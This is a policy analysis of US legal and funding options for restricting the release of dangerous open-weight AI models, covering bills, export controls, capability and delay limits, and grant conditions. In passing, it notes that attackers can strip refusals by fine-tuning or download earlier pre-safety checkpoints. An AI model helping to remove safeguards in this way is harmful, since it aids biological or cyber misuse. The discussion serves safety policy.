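The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This suits open weights much better than an emergency power does, because the weights would stay private until they were approved. Licensing would also hold back a model with inconclusive results, whereas that model could be released under the July FRONTIER text, which requires the Secretary to justify an order at a hearing. Wrongly delaying a model is safer than wrongly releasing one, since nobody can undo an open release, but a slow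 or timid regulator could hold up harmless models for months.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a national capability limit. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them, and models would have to meet government standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes civil penalties and emergency authority for a "serious and immediate danger", and would let states adopt stronger rules. For open weights, the government could require that a model stay below a given level of danger after malicious fine-tuning, though the sponsors have not proposed that wording.

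Their draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule fits an AI agent that breaks into a company by accident, but it fits a terrorist's use of a downloaded model poorly, because the attacker intended the harm and may have retrained the model first. The final text should specify whether open-weight developers would be liable for modified copies.

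Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, though the emergency power would start almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the standards would begin to apply in July 2028. At the current pace, open models would have overtaken today's best closed models by then.

An earlier bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, mentions open release more explicitly than any of these. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the bill's definition of deployment, which includes "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a compute threshold would have to put their models through an Energy Department testing programme before making them available to anyone else. Borrowing the bill's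 definition would remove any doubt about whether MONITOR and SAFE cover open release.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked draft bill, which Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, might make it legally harder than it is today for the government to prevent a dangerous release.

### Can export controls stop publication?

Until Congress acts, export controls are the government's most obvious legal tool. They restrict the movement of goods, technology and information to other countries and to foreign people (Cremean, 2026). Khawam's Lawfare analysis, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), explains that the June order against Anthropic required a licence only for foreign users, but the company switched its models off for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time.

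Although publishing weights looks even more like an export, because the files themselves cross the border, American export rules have long excluded most published technology. Technology counts as published if anyone can get it and pass it on. When the Biden administration first controlled the export of model weights in January 2025, its rule covered only certain closed models and excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes. The Trump administration abandoned that rule four months later.

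The exclusion may apply only after weights are published, so the Commerce Department could send a developer a licence requirement while the files are still private and treat posting them as an export to the whole world. The developer would answer that the rules also protect the act of publishing. The department could also narrow the exclusion, as it did in 2020 for computer files that let a machine make gun parts. Those files stay under control even when somebody posts them online.

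Khawam argues that a developer loses control of a model once it is published, and that export rules work only at the right chokepoints. One is private weights, including copies that a developer sends to foreign partners for early testing. Another is chips, because training a large model and running it for many users both require a lot of them. Cloud companies that run models for customers can refuse service or report misuse. Even Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which calls for the government to abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims, says that firms providing access are often best placed to act. None of these measures stops a person who has already downloaded the weights and owns suitable hardware.

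Limits on release also face a constitutional objection, because American courts are very reluctant to let the government forbid a publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export licensing for encryption software, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that the scheme unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final decision. In 2000 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

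The developer would have a harder case with model weights than with source code. Programmers read source code to learn and exchange ideas, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so a court might treat weights more like a machine than a text. Still, researchers study weights and publish them to share results, and a judge may not want to decide the question for the first time in an emergency.

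The government's best-known success in restraining publication did not last. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. An American developer barred from releasing a model could likewise argue that a comparable Chinese model was already available.

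Export controls can therefore probably delay a particular release if officials learn of it in time and have specific evidence of danger. They are a poor basis for a standing limit on all open weights. A short order about one model, with quick review by a court, would be easier to defend, and section 8 of the FRONTIER Act provides for both the order and the review.

### Limits on training compute

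A law can define its limit by the compute used to train a model, the model's test results, or the time since an equivalent closed model was released. A compute limit is the easiest to administer because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, and an auditor can check the records afterwards without handling dangerous test questions.

Compute is a poor measure of danger, though. Muse Spark Open, which Meta called the most capable American open model, uses 42 billion parameters for each token. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, so the model would reach 10²⁶ operations only after about 400 trillion tokens. Thinking Machines trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens. Unless Meta used far more text than that or did an enormous amount of later training, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would not cover Muse Spark Open, and it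 would not cover small biological models either.

The July FRONTIER text allows the government to raise the compute threshold by regulation but not to lower it. As training methods improve, developers will need less compute to reach the same capability, so the number of dangerous models below the threshold could grow each year.

Compute is still useful as a first filter. A law could require tests of any model trained with more than, say, 10²⁵ operations, and use the results to determine whether the developer may publish it. This lower threshold would require Inkling and Llama 3.1 to be tested without automatically banning either.

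### Limits on test scores

*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules based on capability, with evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. This is a better principle because it addresses what the model can do, but someone must decide which tests count, how hard testers must try to bring out the model's abilities, and whether unclear results should block deployment.

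Who has the burden of proof can decide whether a model may be released. Suppose a law forbids releasing a model if more than a third of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with its help. In a trial of 100 people, 28 succeed. That rate is below the limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 37%. The developer may therefore release the model if the government has to prove that it is over the limit, but not if the developer has to prove that it is under. With 300 people and the same success rate, the upper end of the interval falls to about 33%, just below the limit, so the developer could release the model under either rule.

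The exact test questions should stay secret so that developers can't train a model to fail them. The pass mark, the type of task and the rules for fine-tuning can be public, because developers need them to plan.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, whom Hall quotes, thinks safety increasingly depends on the whole system, including the permissions an AI agent gets. That is right for a business using an open model, but an attacker chooses the agent's permissions, so testers should test an open model with the most capable software they can find.

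A fixed score limit suits biology better than hacking. In biology, the limit can stay in place for years, because a virus is as dangerous next year as this year. In hacking, defenders patch old flaws and get better tools, so an ability that is alarming in 2026 may be routine in 2028. A fixed limit on hacking scores would eventually block the release of ordinary programming models, and the main advantage of a limit based on time is that it avoids this.

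### A twelve-month delay

A delay rule would let an American developer publish weights only a set time after a closed model first reached the same ability, which would give defenders time to prepare. None of the three federal proposals, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, contains such a rule, but one would be simple enough to work out.

Suppose a closed model reaches a new level of hacking ability in month 0. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so a Chinese open model would match it between months 4 and 7. A twelve-month rule would allow the release of American weights at that level in month 12, five to eight months after the Chinese ones. In general, the American delay equals the waiting period minus the open models' lag, so American weights would come out first only if the waiting period were shorter than the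 lag.

| Waiting period | American weights if open models trail by 4 months | American weights if they trail by 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead |
| 6 months | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| 12 months | 8 months behind | 5 months behind |

Recent events fit the estimate, since researchers found GLM-5.3 building complete attacks about five months after Claude Mythos Preview. American weights with that ability could not be released until April 2027, roughly seven months after GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview matched on this one important ability but may not match on others.

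The calculation assumes that:

- an American company has an equally good model ready and publishes it on the first permitted day
- Chinese developers face no similar rule
- the lag stays the same, and does not itself depend on American releases
- everyone uses the same tests to decide which models are equivalent.

The first assumption understates how far behind many American developers would be, since they would not have a model ready. The third is doubtful because Chinese developers may learn from American open weights, so delaying those weights might slow the Chinese ones too. The Chinese lag has also been shrinking. With the institute's earlier estimate of six to ten months, the same twelve-month rule would have put American weights only two to six months behind. A fixed delay therefore puts American developers further behind as Chinese ones catch up.

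Most of the safety benefit comes in the first four to seven months, before attackers can download a comparable Chinese model. On these figures, a six-month rule would preserve most of that benefit with much less harm to competitiveness.

A law would also have to specify which event starts the clock. A company may announce a model, give it to selected partners and sell it to the public on three different dates. Starting the clock at the announcement would reward companies for announcing early, while starting it at public sale could mean that it never starts for a model the developer doesn't sell. NTIA had planned to monitor the difference in capabilities between open and closed models, which would have provided some of the necessary measurements.

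Delaying release protects much less against biological misuse than against hacking, so it would make more sense to combine a fixed score limit for biology with a waiting period of about six months for hacking.

### Would a national limit achieve anything?

Critics usually object that American limits cannot take Chinese open-weight models out of circulation. *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, published in 2025 by the law and national-security journal Just Security, made a version of this argument. A 2026 article in the same journal adds that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push other countries towards Chinese models.

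Events in June illustrate this argument. The day after the US government restricted Anthropic's models, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders, Lawfare reports. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither release can have been a response to the restrictions, because training and preparing a large model takes longer than that. But customers who had just lost access to an American service had good reason to be interested.

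This is a convincing case against shutting down American open models, but a capability limit wouldn't go that far. A ministry that wants a model in its own language doesn't need one that can guide a novice through making a biological virus. The objection deserves more weight for hacking, where a limit would also hold back programming ability.

Similarly, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models, foreign or domestic, a terrible idea, but argues that developers should still have to reduce their models' risks to acceptable levels. The availability of other dangerous products does not normally excuse a manufacturer from making its own safe.

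The objection also depends on a Chinese model already being over the limit. If an American model would be the first to cross it, withholding the weights keeps that capability out of public hands until someone else releases a model that has it. American developers are most likely to be first if they achieve the Action Plan's goal of leading the world in open models, so a national limit would become more useful as that policy succeeded.

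Some supporters of open release want the law to protect it rather than restrict it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbor for American open weights. A safe harbor usually gives legal protection to anyone who meets set conditions, so it could include a capability limit if one condition were that the model stay below that limit.

### A joint limit with China

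The objection about Chinese weights would mostly disappear if China had the same limit. Hall wrote in September that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to discuss AI safety at their meeting that week. Neither government is known to have proposed a joint limit on open weights at the meeting or since.

Washington and Beijing have each considered acting separately. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can supply to them. Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. The American measure was meant to protect investment in frontier models and would leave the Chinese weights online. Chinese restrictions could do more to reduce the supply of dangerous open models, whatever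 Beijing's reasons, but they would not affect copies already abroad.

A joint limit would be easier to check in one respect than most arms agreements, because anyone could download the published weights and test them. Testing after publication would be too late to prevent the harm, so the two governments would also need to test models beforehand, as American and British testers did with Kimi K3. Chinese testers could assess American models in the same way.

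Biology is the obvious place to start, since an engineered virus could spread in both countries and a limit would cost their companies little. The two sides could agree on harmless stand-in tests and a common fine-tuning method while keeping their most sensitive questions private. A limit on hacking would be much harder to negotiate because the two states hack each other and it would restrict the programming models their companies most want to sell.

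## Safety conditions on public support for open models

A federal agency can limit the release of model weights through its own contracts, whereas a joint limit needs Beijing's agreement and a statutory one needs Congress. In return for public money, data or computing time, a developer can agree to have its model tested and to keep the weights private if it fails. Courts would probably accept such a condition more readily than a ban, since a developer that objects can turn down the support.

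The main limit on funding conditions comes from a 2013 Supreme Court case about grants for fighting AIDS abroad. The government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. The Energy Department could therefore set release terms for a model it helps build, but probably not for the same company's other models.

Judging by public documents, agencies have hardly used this power.

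### Genesis-Science-1

On 7 August 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which is to produce open-weight models for scientists in fields such as materials, fusion and biology. It is part of the Genesis Mission, which began with an executive order in November 2025 and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The first model, Genesis-Science-1, was still in development in August 2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models*. The department's partner is Arcee, the start-up that developed the Trinity models.

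Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes how the company and the national laboratories divide the work. Arcee finds the computing power, selects the training data, and trains, evaluates and releases the model. Scientists at the laboratories supply material, define research tasks, design evaluations and check the results. The government thus contributes mainly data and expert time, and the announcement mentions no federal payment to Arcee. It also does not state the model's planned size, though Arcee points to its experience with the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large.

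The laboratories' data could matter more than money. Genesis-Science-1 will train in copies of real research projects, including logs, partial results and records of what went wrong. Scientific papers seldom include such detail, and a model that learns from it should get better at working out why an experiment failed. OpenAI had been reassured that gpt-oss was weak at this kind of troubleshooting in biology. The first projects will cover subjects such as old scientific software, simulations, materials and energy, so the model is unlikely to learn virology from them. But the initiative also covers biology, where the same training method would be riskier.

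Hacking is a more immediate question. Arcee wants Genesis-Science-1 to follow a plan to the end, change its approach when the evidence changes, and recover when tools fail. gpt-oss did all three badly in OpenAI's hacking tests. A model that learns to do them with scientific software may also get better at hacking, even if nobody trains it to hack.

#### Rules for using the model and rules for releasing it

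The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* describes several security controls. Most of them apply to the system that will run the model, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without that system.

| Control | Effect on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|
| Approved tools run in isolated environments | None, since the user chooses the tools and where they run |
| The system records prompts, tool calls and code changes | None, since the user can run the model without the system |
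| People approve decisions about safety, security, publication and resources | None |
| The model gets no blanket access to the department's computers | None, since a downloaded copy has no such access anyway |
| The department reviews its scientific material before handing it over for training | Some, if the review holds back dangerous material that the model can't learn elsewhere |

In context, human approval of "publication" almost certainly means approval to publish the results of research that the model has helped with, not approval to release the weights. The department acknowledges that open weights do not remove the need for evaluations, logs and other precautions, and that the institution using the model must design and enforce them. This is reasonable advice for a university, but a terrorist group would ignore it.

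The review of training material is the only control in the table that could change the weights. But it covers only the material the department contributes, and Arcee chooses the rest. A reviewer who clears documents one at a time may also miss what a model could learn to do from thousands of them.

In these announcements, neither Arcee nor the department mentions testing for biological or chemical misuse before release. On the initiative's website, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) lists five gates for choosing data and other contributions: scientific fit, rights and handling, expert and evaluation readiness, technical integration, and final selection. None concerns what the finished model could help an attacker do. *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a department fact sheet from April 2026, comes closest to such a safeguard. In it, the department promises open tools and benchmarks to test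 each model's "robustness, generalizability, scientific validity, and safety", but it doesn't define safety or make release depend on the result. The contract between Arcee and the department may contain a stricter condition.

The Department of Energy is unusually well placed to add a safety condition. It includes the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and its Los Alamos laboratory has already run a small trial of how much AI helps novices in biology. The department could add a sixth gate for the finished model. Its specialists would test the model after removing its refusals and doing some hostile fine-tuning, and Arcee would publish it only if the result was below an agreed limit.

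The safety conditions would also need to cover models developed outside the department. The department has invited organisations to contribute finished open-weight models, including some for immediate use, and asks for transparency about their origins and training data. If a model fails to meet the conditions, the department can refuse to promote it or supply data for improving it, even if its weights are already public.

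### Federal grants and computing time

The largest public grant for open models goes to Ai2, the nonprofit behind Olmo. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) promised it $75 million, and Nvidia added $77 million, for a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science. The NSF's *NSF and NVIDIA partnership enables Ai2 to develop fully open AI models* presents the grant as carrying out the Action Plan and helping secure American leadership in AI. It lists better prediction of protein function as one early use and includes no safety condition.

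The National Science Foundation (NSF) clearly wants openness in return. According to its award record, *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, Ai2 is to provide powerful, well-documented and up-to-date open models that scientists can adapt with their own data. The award is a cooperative agreement, so NSF expects to be more involved than it would be with an ordinary grant. The record gives the amounts, dates and aims but not the detailed terms. NSF lists the umbrella agreement separately, in *Governing Cooperative Agreement*, with a nominal value of $1.

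By June 2026 NSF had committed $18.1 million of its $75 million to the project, which runs until July 2030. The remaining $57 million or so gives NSF a good opportunity to ask for misuse tests before the models get much stronger. Testing costing $1 million a year for five years would use about 3% of the combined $152 million.

Such a condition isn't urgent for the models Ai2 has produced so far. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) lists mostly small models, including a video model with 8 billion parameters, and Ai2's website for the project, *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, lists the language model Olmo Hybrid at 7 billion. These are far from the strongest open models. But the grant also paid for a cluster of Nvidia chips that began operating in May 2026, and Ai2 plans more models that can use tools and act on their own.

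There is a good argument for publishing everything that public money pays for. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of the work in training a model goes into experiments that precede the final version. If it publishes them, other researchers don't have to pay to repeat them. In its announcement of the award, Ai2 (2025) says it releases everything others need to analyse its models, change them or train them from scratch.

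Ai2 lets people download Olmo 3 from several stages of training, including stages before it learned to follow instructions or refuse them. An attacker wouldn't need to remove the refusals from the final version, because they could download an earlier version without them from the same page. A safety condition should therefore apply to every version that Ai2 publishes.

Filtering the training data fits this kind of openness better, since all the versions would lack the same knowledge. Ai2 could publish the filter's design and the remaining data so outsiders could check the filtering. It should keep the list of removed documents private so attackers can't use it to reassemble them.

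The Action Plan also promotes computing time from the National AI Research Resource. The resource combines computers and services from several agencies and companies, so researchers have to check the terms set by both their award and the owner of the machines. Few awards would provide enough computing time to train a frontier model from scratch, but a small one is enough to modify an existing model, as the $80 retraining of a filtered protein model showed. The size of an award is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs a safety condition. Reviewers could instead ask applicants whether they will train on data about dangerous pathogens and whether they will publish the resulting weights. If the answer to both is yes, the award could require a test first.

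### Rules on dangerous biology

Anyone who takes federal money for biology must follow the government's rules on dangerous experiments. On 20 July 2026, the White House science office approved a new set, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). These rules replace a 2024 policy on research that could create more dangerous pathogens, according to a notice of the same name from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness office. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that they were due to take effect in mid-November.

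The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous by enhancing its properties. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* quotes the policy's definition of life sciences research, which includes bioinformatics, the use of computers to analyse biological data. On a quick reading, the ban might therefore seem to cover a federally funded AI model that can design viruses.

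The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research mostly does not apply to purely computational work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes a passage that separates computer work from laboratory work by applying the policy when researchers propose to make or modify an agent that meets the definition, including one they designed on a computer. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even developing software that could help design new biological agents. The exception is work that involves an entity of concern, such as a country of concern.

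Suppose a university wins a federal grant to fine-tune Genesis-Science-1 on the genomes of human viruses and publishes the new weights. The ban doesn't apply to either step. The ban would apply if the team then asked for money to make one of the model's designs in a laboratory and the design would be more dangerous than the natural virus. If a laboratory in a country of concern helps with the fine-tuning, the exception could bring even the computer work under the policy. Publication alone probably wouldn't trigger the exception, because foreign laboratories can download the weights without taking part in the research.

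The distinction makes sense for research. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, and scientists use the same methods to develop vaccines. Some infectious-disease experts told Infection Control Today that the ban on laboratory work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, and they would probably object more strongly to a ban on software. For open weights, however, the distinction leaves out the person most likely to do harm. The government can refuse to fund a dangerous experiment by a university, but that won't stop an attacker who downloads the university's model and works without government funding.

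The policy tells the White House science office to set up a group of agencies to monitor work that combines biology and AI. That group could propose a narrower rule for published models. For example, the rule could require federally funded teams to test any model they train on viruses dangerous to people before publishing its weights. Teams could still use an untested model privately and publish their scientific findings.

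### Paying for safer open models

Hedlin wants the government to spend far more on open models through an advance market commitment, in which it promises to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet and companies compete to make it. The government would publish objective criteria for performance and safety, then pay a set sum only to American developers whose open models met them. Hedlin estimates that this would take tens of billions of dollars. Even $20 billion would be more than 250 times what NSF has promised Ai2.

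His main reason is that developers who give away their weights have trouble attracting investors. A promised payment would make it easier to raise money before the model is finished. The government would not take shares in the companies, so it should be less tempted to pass a model in order to profit from its release.

The government would set the safety criteria and, as the buyer, presumably judge whether a model met them. CAISI is the obvious body to run the tests, but it could hardly decide on payments of billions of dollars without many more staff. A developer that failed would have a strong incentive to challenge the result, so the contract would need to specify the tests, the amount of hostile fine-tuning and the pass mark from the start.

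A developer whose model fails the government's tests doesn't get paid, but it can still release the weights. After losing a large payment, it may badly need the publicity and income. The simplest fix is to require every developer in the competition to promise not to publish a version that has failed. The contract would also have to define "delivery" as giving the government the weights to test, not posting them online.

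The payment could then encourage the developer to repair the model. Suppose the company expects about the same commercial income from the original and the repaired version. Repairing the model is worthwhile if

*p* × *P* > *C*

where *P* is the payment, *p* is the chance that the repaired version passes, and *C* is the cost of the repair, including income lost through delay. If filtering the data and retraining would cost $600 million and give a 60% chance of passing, the payment has to exceed $1 billion. A small prize might pay for better refusals, but it wouldn't persuade a company to repeat its pretraining.

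The performance criteria could conflict with the safety criteria, because a prize for the best programming model would also reward hacking ability. The government could reduce this conflict by rewarding low cost, reliability and performance in fields such as medicine or engineering, and by setting a fixed safety limit instead of comparing each entry with the latest Chinese model.

Hedlin also suggests that agencies should prefer secure, high-performing American open models when they need to customise a model or run it themselves. This could reward good safeguards at little extra cost, because the agencies are buying models anyway. But a model that loses a contract can still be available for download on Hugging Face.

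His third proposal is that leading closed laboratories sell distillation rights, so that American open developers could legally train on their models' output. The sellers could leave out answers about pathogens or hacking, which would act as another data filter. But they would be helping a competitor, and the open model could still learn general skills that make it more dangerous.

### Antitrust protection in return for open weights

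The Manhattan Institute would offer the largest laboratories legal protection instead of money. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and companies worry that it could apply when they work together on safety. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to ensure that the law doesn't deter legitimate cooperation on AI security risks. Under the institute's plan, laboratories that claimed such protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

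The institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are irregular and hard to plan around. It says the leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear competitors will copy them through distillation. Regular releases would also let many hosting companies offer the same American model, and competition between them should push its price towards the cost of running it.

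The protection is controversial. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down development together. The term "moat-digging" implies that the administration thinks they want to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". The institute's trade partly answers this worry, because the companies would have to give their competitors something valuable. The trade would still be easier to defend if the protection covered only specific activities, such as sharing evidence of attacks, and did not let companies agree on prices or release dates.

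Independent evaluators would judge safety under this plan, which is better than letting each laboratory judge itself. But their independence depends on who chooses and pays them. If the laboratories could choose an evaluator together, they might settle on an undemanding one, and the antitrust protection might make that choice harder to challenge. A clearinghouse like the one the Federation of American Scientists proposes could assign and pay the evaluators instead.

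A model that failed its safety evaluation would stay closed until it passed. It is harder to decide whether its developer should keep the antitrust protection in the meantime. If missing a scheduled release ended the protection, evaluators would face great pressure to pass a dangerous model. If it didn't, a company that never wanted to publish its weights could keep the protection by submitting a model that was sure to fail.

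A fallback release would deal with both problems. If the first model failed the tests, the company would have until a second date to publish an older, smaller or filtered version that passed them. It would lose its protection only if it refused to prepare a safe alternative. The contract would also have to define "capable", or companies could meet the schedule with models nobody wanted.

This plan suits companies such as OpenAI and Google, which have strong closed models and much to gain from working together. Antitrust protection would help a start-up like Arcee much less, since it is more likely to need money. The government could therefore offer both antitrust protection and funding, with the same safety limit for each. If Chinese developers pulled ahead, it could increase the funding or pay for better safeguards without raising the limit.
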